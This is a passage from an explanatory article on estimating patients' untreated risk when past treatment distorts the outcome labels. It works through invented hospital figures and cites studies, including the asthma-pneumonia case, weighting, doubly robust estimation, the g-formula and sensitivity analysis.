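Retraining the model without asthmatics makes it predict their risk as if they were other patients. If severity is also an input, the model predicts an average risk of 13.4% for asthmatics, because more of them are severely ill. That is closer to 25%, but the other patients' outcomes also reflect intensive care.

Labelling all asthmatics as deaths keeps them above any risk cut-off but, as Caruana and colleagues concede, it also conflates receiving care with dying. A model trained this way would rank an asthmatic with mild pneumonia, whose risk of death without treatment is 10%, above a severely ill patient without asthma, whose risk is 30%.

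Accuracy on past records is again a poor guide to which edits to keep. Reversing the term prevents 120 deaths but lowers the AUC on those records from 0.55 to 0.45, so a developer who checked each edit against the old labels would undo it.

### How the effect gets back in

After a feature is dropped, a model can still learn its effect from related features. Suppose the invented records also show who carries an inhaler, and that 90% of the asthmatics and 10% of the others do, regardless of severity or treatment. A model trained on inhalers instead of asthma gives carriers a risk of 6.7% and everyone else 9.0%. Most of the error has returned through the inhaler term, which people may not think to check. The real pneumonia data include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could do the same.

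Setting the term to zero after training is safer, because the other terms stay as they were. In the invented case, the inhaler feature would have added nothing to a model trained with asthma as a feature, so setting the asthma term to zero would remove the whole effect. Real training often splits an effect among related features, and zeroing the asthma term then removes only the part that term holds. Chang and colleagues found that methods favouring a few strong features can show almost no effect for a sensitive feature, such as race, while related features carry its influence. Any pairwise term that includes asthma also needs checking.

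Weld proposes adding information instead of removing it. He argues that if the records showed whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient, a retrained model would probably learn that asthma by itself raises the risk. This could work if some asthmatics had seen a specialist and others hadn't, but it couldn't if every patient had received the same treatment. Caruana gives an example of this in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, no model can learn from its records what those patients' risk would have been without aspirin.

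### What readable models can and can't provide

In the same interview, Caruana argues from experience, without citing a count, that every model trained on medical data has learned half a dozen things that are wrong for its intended use. Black-box models do learn at least some of the same patterns as readable ones. Wang and colleagues also found the drop in risk after age 100 in two black-box models of the pneumonia data, where it was harder to detect. If a readable model is just as accurate, there is little reason to accept one whose errors are harder to find. Liu and Yang's results weaken this argument somewhat, since their auditor found most of the planted flaws in black-box models without seeing inside them, but a hospital that finds an error in a neural network still has no single term to edit.

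Doctors can also help repair models they can read. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes editing sessions with physicians on the research team. One model predicted which children would receive treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and its predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked, and flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't underestimate how sick these children were. The physician tended to prefer false alarms to missed cases. That preference is reasonable for sepsis, but it came from the physician's judgment about which mistakes to risk, not from the data. One data scientist who tried the editing software worried that anyone could "just add whatever relationship they want".

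For the pneumonia model, the same team set the asthma effect to zero. They called this a conservative edit, since asthma may well raise the risk, and said further experiments would have to show whether the model needed more adjustment. In the invented hospital, asthmatics score 0.41 points below other patients before any edit. If the others stay at 9.3%, asthmatics would have to score 1.18 points above them to reach 25%. A doctor could tell from the curve that −0.41 is wrong, but could not tell whether the right number is 0.5, 1.18 or 2.

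## Estimating risk under a stated treatment

A figure such as the asthmatics' 25% has to come from data on people who did not get the treatment. Even if the records include such people, estimating the figure requires assumptions about why they did not get it.

### Treatment as one more predictor

A simple way to try to estimate untreated risk is to include treatment as a model input, train the model on everyone, and set the input to "no". The New Zealand PREDICT equations include such an input, and for the smoker described earlier they give a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 11% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 8% if she doesn't.

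The equations come from 401,752 people who had 15,386 cardiovascular events, according to *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, so a small sample can't explain this result. The likely explanation is again past high blood pressure. *Making predictions under interventions* explains that people join the PREDICT study when a practitioner assesses their heart risk with a web-based program. The program requires their current blood pressure, but not how high it used to be. The model can therefore receive identical data for two women with a pressure of 120, even if one of them had high pressure for twenty years.

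The comparison is also flawed if the woman already takes the drugs, because they are probably part of the reason her pressure is 120. Changing the field to "no" but leaving the 120 in place compares her with women who have that pressure without drugs. Her own pressure would probably rise if she stopped taking them.

### Smoking and covid-19

Williamson, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *OpenSAFELY*, linked the primary-care records of 17,278,392 adults in England to 10,926 deaths from covid-19. Their full model included age, sex, obesity, deprivation, smoking and many illnesses. In that model, current smokers appeared less likely to die than people who had never smoked.

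The table gives hazard ratios for current smokers. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups die, so a value below 1 means smokers died at a lower rate.

| What the model adjusted for | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | 1.14 | 1.05 to 1.23 |
| Age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity | 1.07 | 0.98 to 1.18 |
| Age, sex and chronic lung disease | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.06 |
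| Everything in the full model | 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.97 |

Most of the change came from adding chronic lung disease, which smoking causes. Suppose 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have lung disease, and the risk of death is 4% with lung disease and 1% without it, whether or not the person smokes. Smokers then have a 1.9% risk of death and non-smokers 1.3%. But a model that includes lung disease would estimate that smoking has no effect, because smokers and non-smokers with the same lung disease status have the same risk.

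That explains a ratio that falls to 1, and van Geloven and colleagues suggest how it could fall below 1. Lung disease can also come from an inherited weakness that makes covid-19 more dangerous. Among people with lung disease, non-smokers are more likely than smokers to have this weakness, so smokers appear to be at lower risk.

Williamson and colleagues warned readers not to treat their estimates as causal effects, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers at first did, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people. Later studies did not find that smoking was protective. In *Risk of death due to COVID-19 among current and former smokers*, a Dutch study, current smokers had an 8% higher risk of death than people who had never smoked, a difference that could be due to chance. *Association between smoking status and death from COVID-19 in South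 Korea* found a higher risk of death among infected people who smoked.

### When a treatment field works

van Geloven and colleagues list what the method needs. The model's other features must account for all the confounding, the way people entered the data must not have created a false link, and none of the other features may be a consequence of the treatment. The PREDICT equations fail the first requirement, and the full OpenSAFELY model fails the third.

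Developers seldom choose features with these requirements in mind. They usually keep any feature that improves accuracy, and a feature affected by treatment can improve it a great deal. Arnold, Davies and colleagues argue in *Reflection on modern methods* (2020) that prediction and causal questions call for different choices of features, even when the models use the same formula.

In *Causal Thinking for Decision Making on EHR*, Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict death in intensive care patients with sepsis. Using measurements from the first 24 hours, it had an AUC of 0.80. But a doctor deciding which fluids to give has only the measurements taken before the fluids, and with those alone, the model's AUC fell to 0.75. A model trained on the earlier measurements reached 0.79.

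In the invented hospital, a model with a treatment field can estimate untreated risk correctly if it also includes asthma and severity and is flexible enough for the benefit of intensive care to differ between groups. Setting the field to "no" then gives the correct risk of 35% for severe asthmatics. In the simulations by Groenwold and colleagues, this method also led to treatment being wrongly withheld least often when the model had both predictors of the outcome.

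To estimate untreated risk with a model that has a treatment field, the field has to be set to "no" for everyone, including people who got the treatment. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) tested a model with a treatment field on simulated people whose untreated risk was known. The model severely underestimated that risk among treated people. The paper doesn't specify which value the field had when the model made its predictions. If the field kept each person's actual treatment, the model was predicting treated people's risk with treatment, which would explain the underestimate.

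A developer can also train separate models on treated and untreated patients. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off. A single model is trained on everyone, which can reduce noise, but it may give so little weight to the treatment field that it underestimates the benefit of treatment. Two models avoid this, but each is trained on only one group. This is a particular problem when one group is much smaller, as in the invented hospital, which has 540 treated severe asthmatics but only 60 untreated ones.

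### Three conditions

All the methods in this section rely on the same three conditions.

To estimate risk without treatment, we must assume that among patients with the same recorded features, those who got the treatment would have had the same risk without it as those who didn't. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability or ignorability. No amount of data can confirm it, because nobody observes how the treated patients would have done without treatment.

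**Positivity** requires that every kind of patient had some chance of getting each option the developer wants to compare. To estimate only the untreated risk, it is enough that each kind had some chance of going untreated.

**A well-defined treatment.** Each patient's recorded outcome must be the potential outcome for the option they got, and that option must mean roughly the same thing for everyone. "No intensive care" can mean close observation on a ward or staying at home. If the invented asthmatics who missed intensive care stayed on a ward, their death rate measures the risk on a ward, and the risk at home could be higher. One patient's treatment must also not affect another's outcome. This can fail when an intensive care unit is full, because giving one patient a bed leaves another without one.

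Under these conditions, the untreated risk, which involves the unseen outcome Y0, equals something that the records contain:

P(Y0 = 1 | *x*) = P(Y0 = 1 | *x*, untreated) = P(label = 1 | *x*, untreated)

The first step holds because the patients are comparable, and the second because an untreated patient's label is Y0. Positivity ensures there are untreated patients with features *x* to learn from. A randomised trial meets the first two conditions by design, but van Geloven and colleagues point out that trials are often small and have strict entry rules.

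Gutman and colleagues advise developers to start with a single decision, made at a definite time, between a few options that would suit most of the patients. Their example is how to manage diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, in patients hospitalized with heart failure who develop a kidney injury. Fixing the time determines which features the model may use and narrows the search for confounders to what the doctors could have known then.

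Coston and colleagues suggest dropping cases in which one decision was nearly certain, since staff already know what to do there. This is reasonable if staff keep making those decisions without the model, but dangerous if the hospital later uses the model for those cases, because the model would have learned nothing about them.

### Could the pneumonia data have given an answer?

The 14,199 Pittsburgh patients were all in hospital, so no method could have determined anyone's risk at home from their records. The records also didn't show who went to intensive care, so they couldn't have been used to determine the risk in hospital without it.

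The team's later dataset included outpatients, so it could support estimates of risk under home treatment for the kinds of patient doctors sometimes sent home. It would still have provided little evidence for very sick patients, whom doctors rarely send home.

Software can still produce risk estimates for a group in which positivity fails. Suppose the invented hospital had sent all 600 severe asthmatics to intensive care. The developer would still have untreated risks for the other three groups: 10% for mild asthmatics, 30% for severe patients without asthma and 7.5% for mild patients without asthma. Asthma raises the risk of mild patients by 2.5 percentage points, so a formula that adds risks would predict an untreated risk of 32.5% for severe asthmatics. Logistic regression, which multiplies odds, would predict 37%. The true figure is 35%, but the developer could not tell from the data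 which formula was closer.

### Recovering the 25% in two ways

In the original invented hospital, 19.4% of the asthmatics who did not receive intensive care died. Two standard methods can use data from these patients to arrive at the correct figure of 25%.

*Standardisation* is the method that gave the 25% in the first place. It averages the untreated risks in the two severity groups, in the proportions found among all asthmatics:

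0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 10% = 21% + 4% = **25%**

*Inverse probability weighting* changes how much each patient counts, not the risks themselves. It starts from the *propensity score*, the probability that a patient with given features was treated. The score was 90% for severe asthmatics, so one in ten went untreated, and each untreated patient counts as ten. For mild asthmatics, the score was 75%, so each untreated patient counts as four.

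| Untreated asthmatics | Patients | Deaths | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 60 | 21 | 10 | 600 | 210 |
| Mild | 100 | 10 | 4 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 31 | | 1,000 | 250 |

The weighted group has the same size and severity as the full group of asthmatics, and it has 250 deaths in 1,000.

Large weights make the estimate less certain. One more death among the 60 untreated severe patients would add ten to the estimated number of deaths. Chance would typically move the 25% estimate by about 4 percentage points, even though the hospital has records of 1,000 asthmatics. If doctors had sent 99% of severe asthmatics to intensive care, only six would have gone untreated. Each would then count 100 times, and chance would typically move the estimate by about 12 points.

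The two methods agree exactly here because the table has only two severity groups, and the developer can count the patients in each. With dozens of features, hardly any two patients are alike, so the developer has to use models instead of counts. Standardisation needs a model of the outcome without treatment, weighting needs a model of who gets treated, and either model can be wrong.

### Doubly robust estimation

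A *doubly robust* estimator uses both models, and gives the right answer in large samples if either of them is right. The version that Coston and colleagues use for the average untreated risk is

(1/*n*) × Σ [ *s*(*x*) + (1 − *T*) / (1 − *e*(*x*)) × (*Y* − *s*(*x*)) ]

Here *n* is the number of patients, and Σ sums over them. *s*(*x*) is the outcome model's prediction without treatment, *e*(*x*) is the propensity score, *T* is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, and *Y* is the label. The calculation starts with each patient's prediction. For untreated patients, whose outcomes without treatment were observed, it then adds the prediction's error, weighted as before. For treated patients, 1 − *T* is zero, so no error is added.

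Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts a 19.4% risk of death for every asthmatic, while the propensity scores are correct. Among the 60 untreated severe patients, the model predicts 11.625 deaths, but 21 occurred. That error of 9.375 deaths, weighted by 10, adds 93.75. Among the 100 untreated mild patients, the model predicts 19.375 deaths, but only 10 occurred. That error, weighted by 4, subtracts 37.5. The net correction is 56.25 deaths per 1,000, which raises the estimate from 19.4% to 25%.

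If the outcome model is right and the propensity scores are wrong, the errors within each severity group add up to zero. Multiplying each sum by the wrong weight still gives zero, so the estimate stays at 25%.

| Which models use severity | Standardisation | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Only the treatment model | 19.4% | 25% | 25% |
| Only the outcome model | 25% | 19.4% | 25% |
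| Neither | 19.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% |

The estimator therefore protects against a mistake in one of the two models, but not against related mistakes in both, which will occur if the hospital never recorded severity.

Combining the two models also helps when both are flexible and slightly wrong, as they usually are, because the remaining error in the estimate depends on the product of the two models' errors. If each is off by about a tenth, the product is about a hundredth. Developers can therefore use flexible methods whose errors shrink slowly as data are added and still get a fairly precise average, provided they train the two models on different patients from the ones they average over.

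The same formula can produce a prediction for each kind of patient as well as an average. In the *DR-learner*, one of the methods that Gutman and colleagues list, the developer calculates a value of this type for each patient and trains another model on those values. Individual values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With the correct models, an untreated severe asthmatic gets 6.85 if they died and −3.15 if they lived, while a treated one gets 0.35. The average over all 600 severe asthmatics is the correct risk, 0.35.

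### Scores for child welfare calls

Coston and colleagues compared a score for untreated risk with an ordinary risk score, using more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, so investigation is the treatment. The label was a new report about the child within six months. Earlier tools had predicted whether the child would be placed outside the home, but that can happen only after an investigation, so it can't be used to estimate what would happen without one.

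The researchers trained the ordinary model on all the calls, and the other model only on calls that staff hadn't investigated. Training on untreated cases works only if the model's inputs include every reason for the decision. That is more plausible here than in most hospitals, because the records held over 1,000 features, including the staff's own ratings of risk and danger. Coston and colleagues think these features cover most of what the staff used, though they accept that nobody can test this.

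The two models ranked families very differently. Children whom social workers later placed outside the home were presumably among those in most danger. If each model had chosen half of all calls for investigation, about the share that staff investigated, the ordinary model would have missed nearly half of these children and the other model 27%. At ranking investigated families by their chance of a placement, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the other had 0.62.

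The ordinary model also rated more cases as high-risk among the calls staff had dismissed than among those that led to services or a placement. This is the same as the asthma error, because the families who got help were less likely to be reported again.

An AUC of 0.62 is low, and placements reflect the same agency's judgment, so a model could predict them by reproducing the agency's mistakes. But neither model was trained to predict placements, and only the one trained to estimate untreated risk ranked these families better than chance. The ordinary model had looked better when tested against the recorded labels, which is why Coston and colleagues also developed weighted measures of performance.

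### Comparing the estimates with trials

A more demanding test is to estimate an effect that randomised trials have already measured. Doutreligne and colleagues did this for albumin, a blood protein that doctors give to some patients with sepsis alongside crystalloids, cheaper salt solutions. Pooled trials found no clear effect on death within 28 days (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08).

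The researchers used intensive care records of 18,421 patients, of whom 3,559 got albumin as well as crystalloids in their first 24 hours. The two groups differed in ways that could bias a simple comparison in either direction. Patients who got albumin had more organ failure (an average score of 6.9 against 5.7), but fewer of them were emergency admissions (31% against 57%).

The estimated effect of albumin on deaths depended on the method. The researchers tried weighting, outcome models and two kinds of doubly robust estimator, each with both logistic regression and random forests. The logistic regression versions suggested that albumin reduced deaths, while the random forest versions showed no effect, in line with the trials. Matching patients with similar propensity scores gave an implausibly large benefit. Some estimates fell outside one another's confidence intervals, so the intervals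 left out much of the uncertainty.

Random forests probably did better because they can fit curved relationships that logistic regression misses. But the researchers preferred them partly because their estimates matched the trial results, so that match is weak evidence that the method would succeed without a trial to check it against. A developer with only logistic regression and no trials to consult could have concluded that albumin saves lives. A doubly robust estimator wouldn't have prevented this, because both of its models would have had the same limitation.

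Albumin appeared markedly more effective when the researchers counted treatment given at any time in the first 72 hours, because patients had to survive long enough to get it. This is the immortal time bias described earlier.

After choosing a method, the researchers looked for groups that responded differently to albumin. It appeared to help patients with septic shock, men, people aged 60 or over, and white patients. The septic shock result is the most credible because one trial had also found it. The apparent benefit for white patients could easily come from differences in their care.

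### Treatment that starts later

So far, each patient has faced a single treatment decision. When doctors start treatment later, they often do so because the patient's health has changed. The next invented example follows 1,000 pneumonia patients on an ordinary ward. By the second day, 400 have got worse, and doctors send most of these to intensive care.

| Condition on day 2 | Sent to intensive care | Deaths | Stayed on the ward | Deaths |
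|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 300 | 30 (10%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Stable | 60 | 3 (5%) | 540 | 27 (5%) |

Of the 1,000 patients, 100 died, so the risk under current care is 10%. Suppose doctors' choices on day 2 depended only on the patient's condition and chance. Then if nobody had gone to intensive care, 40% of the 400 and 5% of the 600 would have died, which is 190 deaths, or 19%.

Adjusting for the patients' features on arrival doesn't recover the 19%, because the doctors were responding to something that happened afterwards. Adding the patients' condition on day 2 to the model as another feature doesn't help a doctor making a prediction on arrival, who doesn't know it yet. It also creates another problem if some patients also get treatment on the first day.

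Suppose an early treatment works only by reducing the share of patients who get worse from 40% to 20%. If no one received intensive care, the treatment would lower the risk of death from 19% to 12%. A model that includes patients' condition on day 2 would estimate no benefit, because it compares patients who got worse with others who got worse, and the early treatment makes no difference among them. Adjusting for lung disease when studying the effect of smoking is the same mistake. Ordinary adjustment can't avoid both errors, since leaving the condition out distorts the estimated effect of intensive care and including it hides the effect of the early treatment.

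*Censoring with weights* handles this by ending each patient's follow-up when treatment starts, then weighting the remaining patients to represent similar patients who were censored. Censoring alone leaves 640 patients and 67 deaths, a risk of 10.5%, which is too low because most of the patients who got worse were censored. A quarter of the patients who got worse stayed on the ward, so each of them counts four times. Of the stable patients, 90% stayed, so each counts 1.11 times. The weighted deaths are 160 + 30 = 190 out of 1,000 patients, a risk of 19%.

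Over a longer period, the developer multiplies the chances of remaining untreated in each interval. A patient with an 80% chance in each of three months has a 51% chance overall and gets a weight of about 2. Weights can grow very large over years of follow-up, especially for patients who stay untreated while their health gets worse.

The *g-formula* extends standardisation to several points in time. The developer models how patients' health changes and how likely they are to die, given their history and treatment so far. The program then follows each patient forwards with the treatment fixed by the plan. If nobody goes to intensive care, the calculation is

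0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5% = **19%**

The plan can also respond to the patient's health. Sending patients to intensive care only if they get worse would give a risk of 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 5% = 7%. With many features and dozens of time steps, the program simulates a large number of patients instead, drawing each change in health at random from the model.

Weighting depends on a good model of the doctors' decisions, while the g-formula depends on good models of the illness, whose small errors can build up over many steps. Both methods need the three conditions to hold at every treatment decision. Xu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by taking the size of statins' benefit from trials, but that is possible only where suitable trials exist.

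### Prostate cancer without surgery

In *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) applied the g-formula to data on men in Turin with prostate cancer that had not yet spread. They tested whether a model that ignores surgery would still be accurate if nobody had surgery. The model, from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, uses age, a blood test, tumour stage and biopsy results to predict whether the cancer will spread.

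Of the 710 men in the analysis, 302 had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis. Within five years, the cancer had spread in 48 men, and 83 had died of other causes. Such a death is a *competing event*, because a man who dies of a heart attack can't later develop metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body).

The researchers divided the five years into months. For each month, they modelled a man's chances of metastasis and of death from other causes, given his features and whether he had had surgery. They then simulated 7,090 men with the same mix of features, none of whom had surgery, and refitted the prediction model to them.

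| | Observed care | Simulated, no surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Metastasis within five years | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Death from other causes within five years | 11.7% | 14.9% |

Surgery appeared to make little difference to the predictions. Among the simulated men, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.83 and the refitted one 0.84. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread by the right amount, was 1.07 for the ordinary model and 1.02 for the refitted one. When the researchers applied both models to the real men and sorted the predicted risks into bands, mostly 5 points wide, 7.1% of the men moved to a higher band and 4.5% to a lower one.

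The result is less reassuring than it looks. The data included only 48 cases of metastasis, too few to show clearly what surgery does. The estimated hazard ratio was 0.64, but its confidence interval ran from 0.32, a very large benefit, to 1.29, a moderate harm. The narrow confidence intervals for the models' accuracy leave out this uncertainty because they were calculated as if the simulation were correct. The ordinary model also underestimated the risk among men in the real data who hadn't had surgery.

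The comparison doesn't test the g-formula on the problem of later treatment either. Zugna and colleagues modelled surgery as a choice made at diagnosis, so they didn't have to model changes in health that led to it. "No surgery" also included radiotherapy, hormones and watching the cancer, which makes it harder to meet the condition that the treatment be well defined. They cite a study of patients with HIV, by Dickerman and colleagues, in which the g-formula did reveal serious, systematic miscalibration in prediction models for populations treated under different strategies.

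The clearest warning is that men who had surgery died of other causes at only 39% of the rate of men who didn't, even after adjustment for age, other illnesses and social deprivation. Removing the prostate is very unlikely to protect men from heart disease and strokes that much. Zugna and colleagues think surgeons probably chose men who were healthier in ways the recorded features didn't fully capture. The simulation treated this difference as an effect of surgery, so simulating the men without surgery raised the number of deaths from other causes. Some of the simulated men who died this way would otherwise have lived long enough for their cancer to spread, so the 7.4% is probably slightly too low. The researchers had also simulated the care the men actually received, but that check didn't reveal the problem because its results closely matched the real ones.

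## When doctors acted on information the records lack

The invented hospital recorded the severity of each patient's pneumonia, which made it possible to recover the asthmatics' untreated risk of 25%. Suppose it hadn't. Its records on the 1,000 asthmatics then shrink to this:

| | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 840 | 33 (3.9%) |
| No intensive care | 160 | 31 (19.4%) |

As before, standardisation, weighting and doubly robust estimation all give an untreated risk of 19.4% when they can't use severity. Nothing in the table shows that this is wrong, because a second hospital whose doctors chose the 840 by lottery could have produced the same numbers, and there 19.4% would be right. The hospitals differ only in how many of the 840 would have died without intensive care (219 in the first, about 163 in the second), which neither can look up. Gutman and colleagues note that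 measuring the missing factor can reduce this kind of error.

A European study of intensive care may show the same problem in real data. In *Benefits of ICU admission in critically ill patients*, Pirracchio, Sprung and colleagues (2011) followed 8,201 patients whom doctors had considered for intensive care. The doctors admitted 6,752 of them. The admitted patients had 26% lower odds of dying in hospital than the others, but 25% higher odds after adjustment for 35 recorded features. Matching patients with similar propensity scores gave almost the same result as this adjustment. Intensive care may have harmed some of these patients, but the researchers also thought that doctors deciding on admission probably could not measure everything that affected survival. If the admitted patients were sicker in ways that the 35 features missed, adjustment would make a helpful treatment look harmful.

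### How wrong could the estimate be?

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how far hidden confounding of a given strength could move an estimate. One common version is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan proposed in 2006. It limits the factor by which a patient's true odds of treatment may differ from the odds estimated from the recorded features. This limit is written Γ (gamma). Setting Γ to 1 assumes no hidden confounding, while setting it to 2 allows the true odds to be anywhere from half to twice the estimated odds.

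Of the 1,000 asthmatics, 160 went untreated, so each of them gets a weight of 1,000/160 = 6.25. A weight minus one equals the odds of treatment, here 5.25 (840 to 160). With a limit of 1.75, the true weight of any untreated asthmatic must lie between

1 + 5.25 / 1.75 = **4** and 1 + 5.25 × 1.75 = **10.19**.

The lowest possible risk comes from giving the 31 patients who died the smallest weight and the 129 survivors the largest:

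(31 × 4) / (31 × 4 + 129 × 10.19) = 124 / 1,438 = **8.6%**

Swapping the weights gives the highest:

(31 × 10.19) / (31 × 10.19 + 129 × 4) = 316 / 832 = **38.0%**

The true 25% is inside this range. Even the lower end is above the observed risk of 6.4%, so intensive care would still benefit asthmatics under hidden confounding of this strength. But the range allows for anything from 22 to 316 deaths prevented per 1,000, and a hospital could not use it to determine whether asthmatics' untreated risk was above 10%. Gutman and colleagues suggest that a program should make no recommendation when the range for a treatment's effect includes both benefit and harm. Here the whole range indicates benefit, but a doctor with one free bed also needs to know how large the benefit is.

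The result depends heavily on Γ, which can't be estimated from the data. For the invented asthmatics, 1.75 is the smallest limit that gives a range including the true risk, but only someone who had seen the severity column could know that. For the patients without asthma, the same limit gives a range of 8.7% to 11.7%, which misses their true risk of 12%. Doctors sent half of the severe patients in that group to intensive care but only 14% of the group as a whole, so the limit would have to be about 6.1 to allow for that difference.

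One way to choose Γ is to measure how much a recorded feature changes the odds of treatment and assume that the missing one changes them no more. In the invented hospital, ignoring asthma would change patients' estimated odds of treatment by a factor of up to 5.9. With Γ set to 5.9, the range for asthmatics' risk of death without intensive care runs from 1.4% to 80%. The lower end is impossible, because 31 of the 1,000 asthmatics (3.1%) died without intensive care.

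### Training a score for the worst case

Impossible values appear because the simple calculation lets the weights add up to any total. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adds conditions that rule out many of these values. The method is meant for decisions such as who gets housing, where a caseworker may learn about domestic violence in conversation and never write it down.

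Their first extra condition is that the weighted untreated people add up to the whole population, and their second is that they have the same mix of recorded features. In the invented hospital, the 160 untreated asthmatics must therefore stand for exactly 1,000 asthmatics. If those who died have the smallest weight, 4, they stand for 124 people, and the survivors must stand for the other 876. With the limit back at 1.75, the range narrows to between 12.4% and 31.6%, which is now entirely above the 10% cut-off.

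The last condition, which Edmonds and colleagues call *historical rationality*, assumes that decision-makers used whatever they knew beyond the records, on average, to help those in more danger. Under this assumption, the untreated risk can't be lower than the ordinary weighting estimate, so the range for asthmatics becomes 19.4% to 31.6%.

Edmonds and colleagues use these conditions to train a risk score. For each candidate score, their program finds the weights, among those the conditions allow, that make the score fit the outcomes worst. It then chooses the score with the best worst-case fit.

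The researchers tested the method on 15 public datasets, most of them unrelated to medicine, such as wine quality and spam email. They used each dataset's real labels as the outcomes without treatment, then simulated who got treated. The simulated decision depended partly on the outcome, which the models couldn't see for treated cases. Because the researchers had the real labels, they could check the models' predictions for those cases, but the confounding has a simple, artificial form.

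The table shows calibration error, the average gap between predicted risks and the share of people who had the outcome. A model trained on everyone's untreated outcome had an error of 0.050.

| Largest effect of hidden information on the odds of treatment | Ordinary weighting | Robust score, Γ = 2.7 | Robust score, Γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.061 | 0.074 | 0.117 |
| 7.4 times | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.129 |
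| 20 times | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.145 |
| 55 times | 0.253 | 0.211 | 0.170 |

Ordinary weighting gets steadily worse as hidden confounding grows. In the last row, its predictions fit the outcomes worse than giving everyone a risk of 50%. The robust score loses much less accuracy, but in the first row, where there was no hidden confounding, guarding against a great deal of it nearly doubled the calibration error.

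The method helps less with ranking people, and ranking matters most when beds or homes are scarce. In the last row, the correlation with the best possible ranking was 0.49 for weighting and 0.51 for the robust score with the limit at 20, against 0.88 for the model given all the information. Worst-case training makes predictions more cautious, but it can't restore the missing information about who was in danger.

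The assumption of historical rationality can also be false, because doctors sometimes withhold treatment from patients they consider too ill to benefit. When Edmonds and colleagues simulated decision-makers who favoured lower-risk people in this way, the full method had a calibration error of 0.149, compared with 0.137 for ordinary weighting. Without the rationality condition, the method's error was 0.111. A developer therefore has to ask the doctors how they used information that the records lack.

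### Finding severity in the notes

Some of what doctors knew may be in the records, but in a form that a table of features leaves out. For example, a note might describe a patient as struggling to breathe even though no field records severity. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) makes the same point about medical images, which can influence both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

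*Personalized Treatment Effect Estimation from Unstructured Data* (Arno and Demeester, 2025) compares ways of using notes. In the simplest, called the plug-in method, a language model turns each note into a list of numbers, and a developer adjusts for those numbers as if they were ordinary features. This works if the numbers keep everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. If a doctor noticed such a symptom but didn't write it down, or the numbers leave it out, the bias remains.

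The other methods need the confounders themselves for some of the training patients, which an expert might supply by reading the charts and marking each symptom. In one method, the developer uses the annotated patients to calculate the doubly robust value for each person's treatment effect, then trains a model to predict those values from the note alone, so nobody has to annotate the charts of new patients. The method still assumes that the experts marked every confounder.

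Arno and Demeester tested these methods on 10,000 synthetic patient records with notes written by GPT-4, and on real intensive care notes with simulated treatments and outcomes. They varied the share of training records with annotations from 2.5% to 50%. The annotation methods improved as that share grew, but they beat the plug-in method only when the share was large.

Suppose a program reads severity from the notes at the invented hospital and is right for 90% of patients in every group, whether mild or severe, treated or untreated. Adjusting for its output gives an untreated risk of 22.9% for asthmatics, which leaves about two-fifths of the original error. Suppose also that an expert reads the charts of 200 randomly chosen asthmatics and is always right. The estimate from those charts is correct on average, but only about 32 of the patients are untreated, so chance would typically move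 the estimate by about 9 percentage points. The program's estimate is slightly biased but uses all 1,000 records, so it will usually be closer to the true risk of 25%.

With more records, chance matters less, and the expert's annotations become the better choice. The tests may also overstate how well the plug-in method works, because GPT-4 wrote the synthetic notes from the same symptoms that acted as confounders, whereas busy doctors leave things out of their notes. Both datasets contained only text, so the results don't show how well the methods would work on X-rays.

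### Taking the effect from a trial

In a randomised trial, unrecorded severity can't influence who gets the treatment. In a large trial of the invented asthma patients, the risk of death would be 25% without intensive care and 3.8% with it.

Such a trial would often be unethical, as with home treatment in Pittsburgh. Strict entry rules can also make its patients different from those the model is meant for.

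Developers can sometimes combine a trial with ordinary records by taking only the relative effect from the trial. In the invented trial, intensive care multiplies the risk of death by 0.152. The hospital's records show 33 deaths among the treated asthmatics, so about 33 / 0.152 = 217 of them would have died without treatment. Adding the 31 deaths among the untreated gives 248 in 1,000, or 24.8%, which is almost exactly the right answer and requires no data on severity.

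This calculation assumes that the treatment reduces risk by the same proportion in the hospital's treated patients as in the trial. If the trial had enrolled only mild asthmatics, whose risk intensive care cuts by 80%, the estimate would be 19.6%. If the trial had put the reduction at 90%, perhaps by chance, the estimate would be 36.1%. These errors are large because the calculation divides by a small number. Such errors would matter less for Xu and colleagues, who took a 25% reduction for statins from trials. If the true reduction had been 20% or 30%, the untreated risk of people on statins would have changed by less than a tenth.

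A developer can easily apply a trial's relative effect to the wrong starting risk. If they took the asthmatics' 6.4% risk under current care as the risk without treatment, intensive care would appear to save 5.4 in every 100 of them, when the correct figure is 21.2.

### Doctors with different habits

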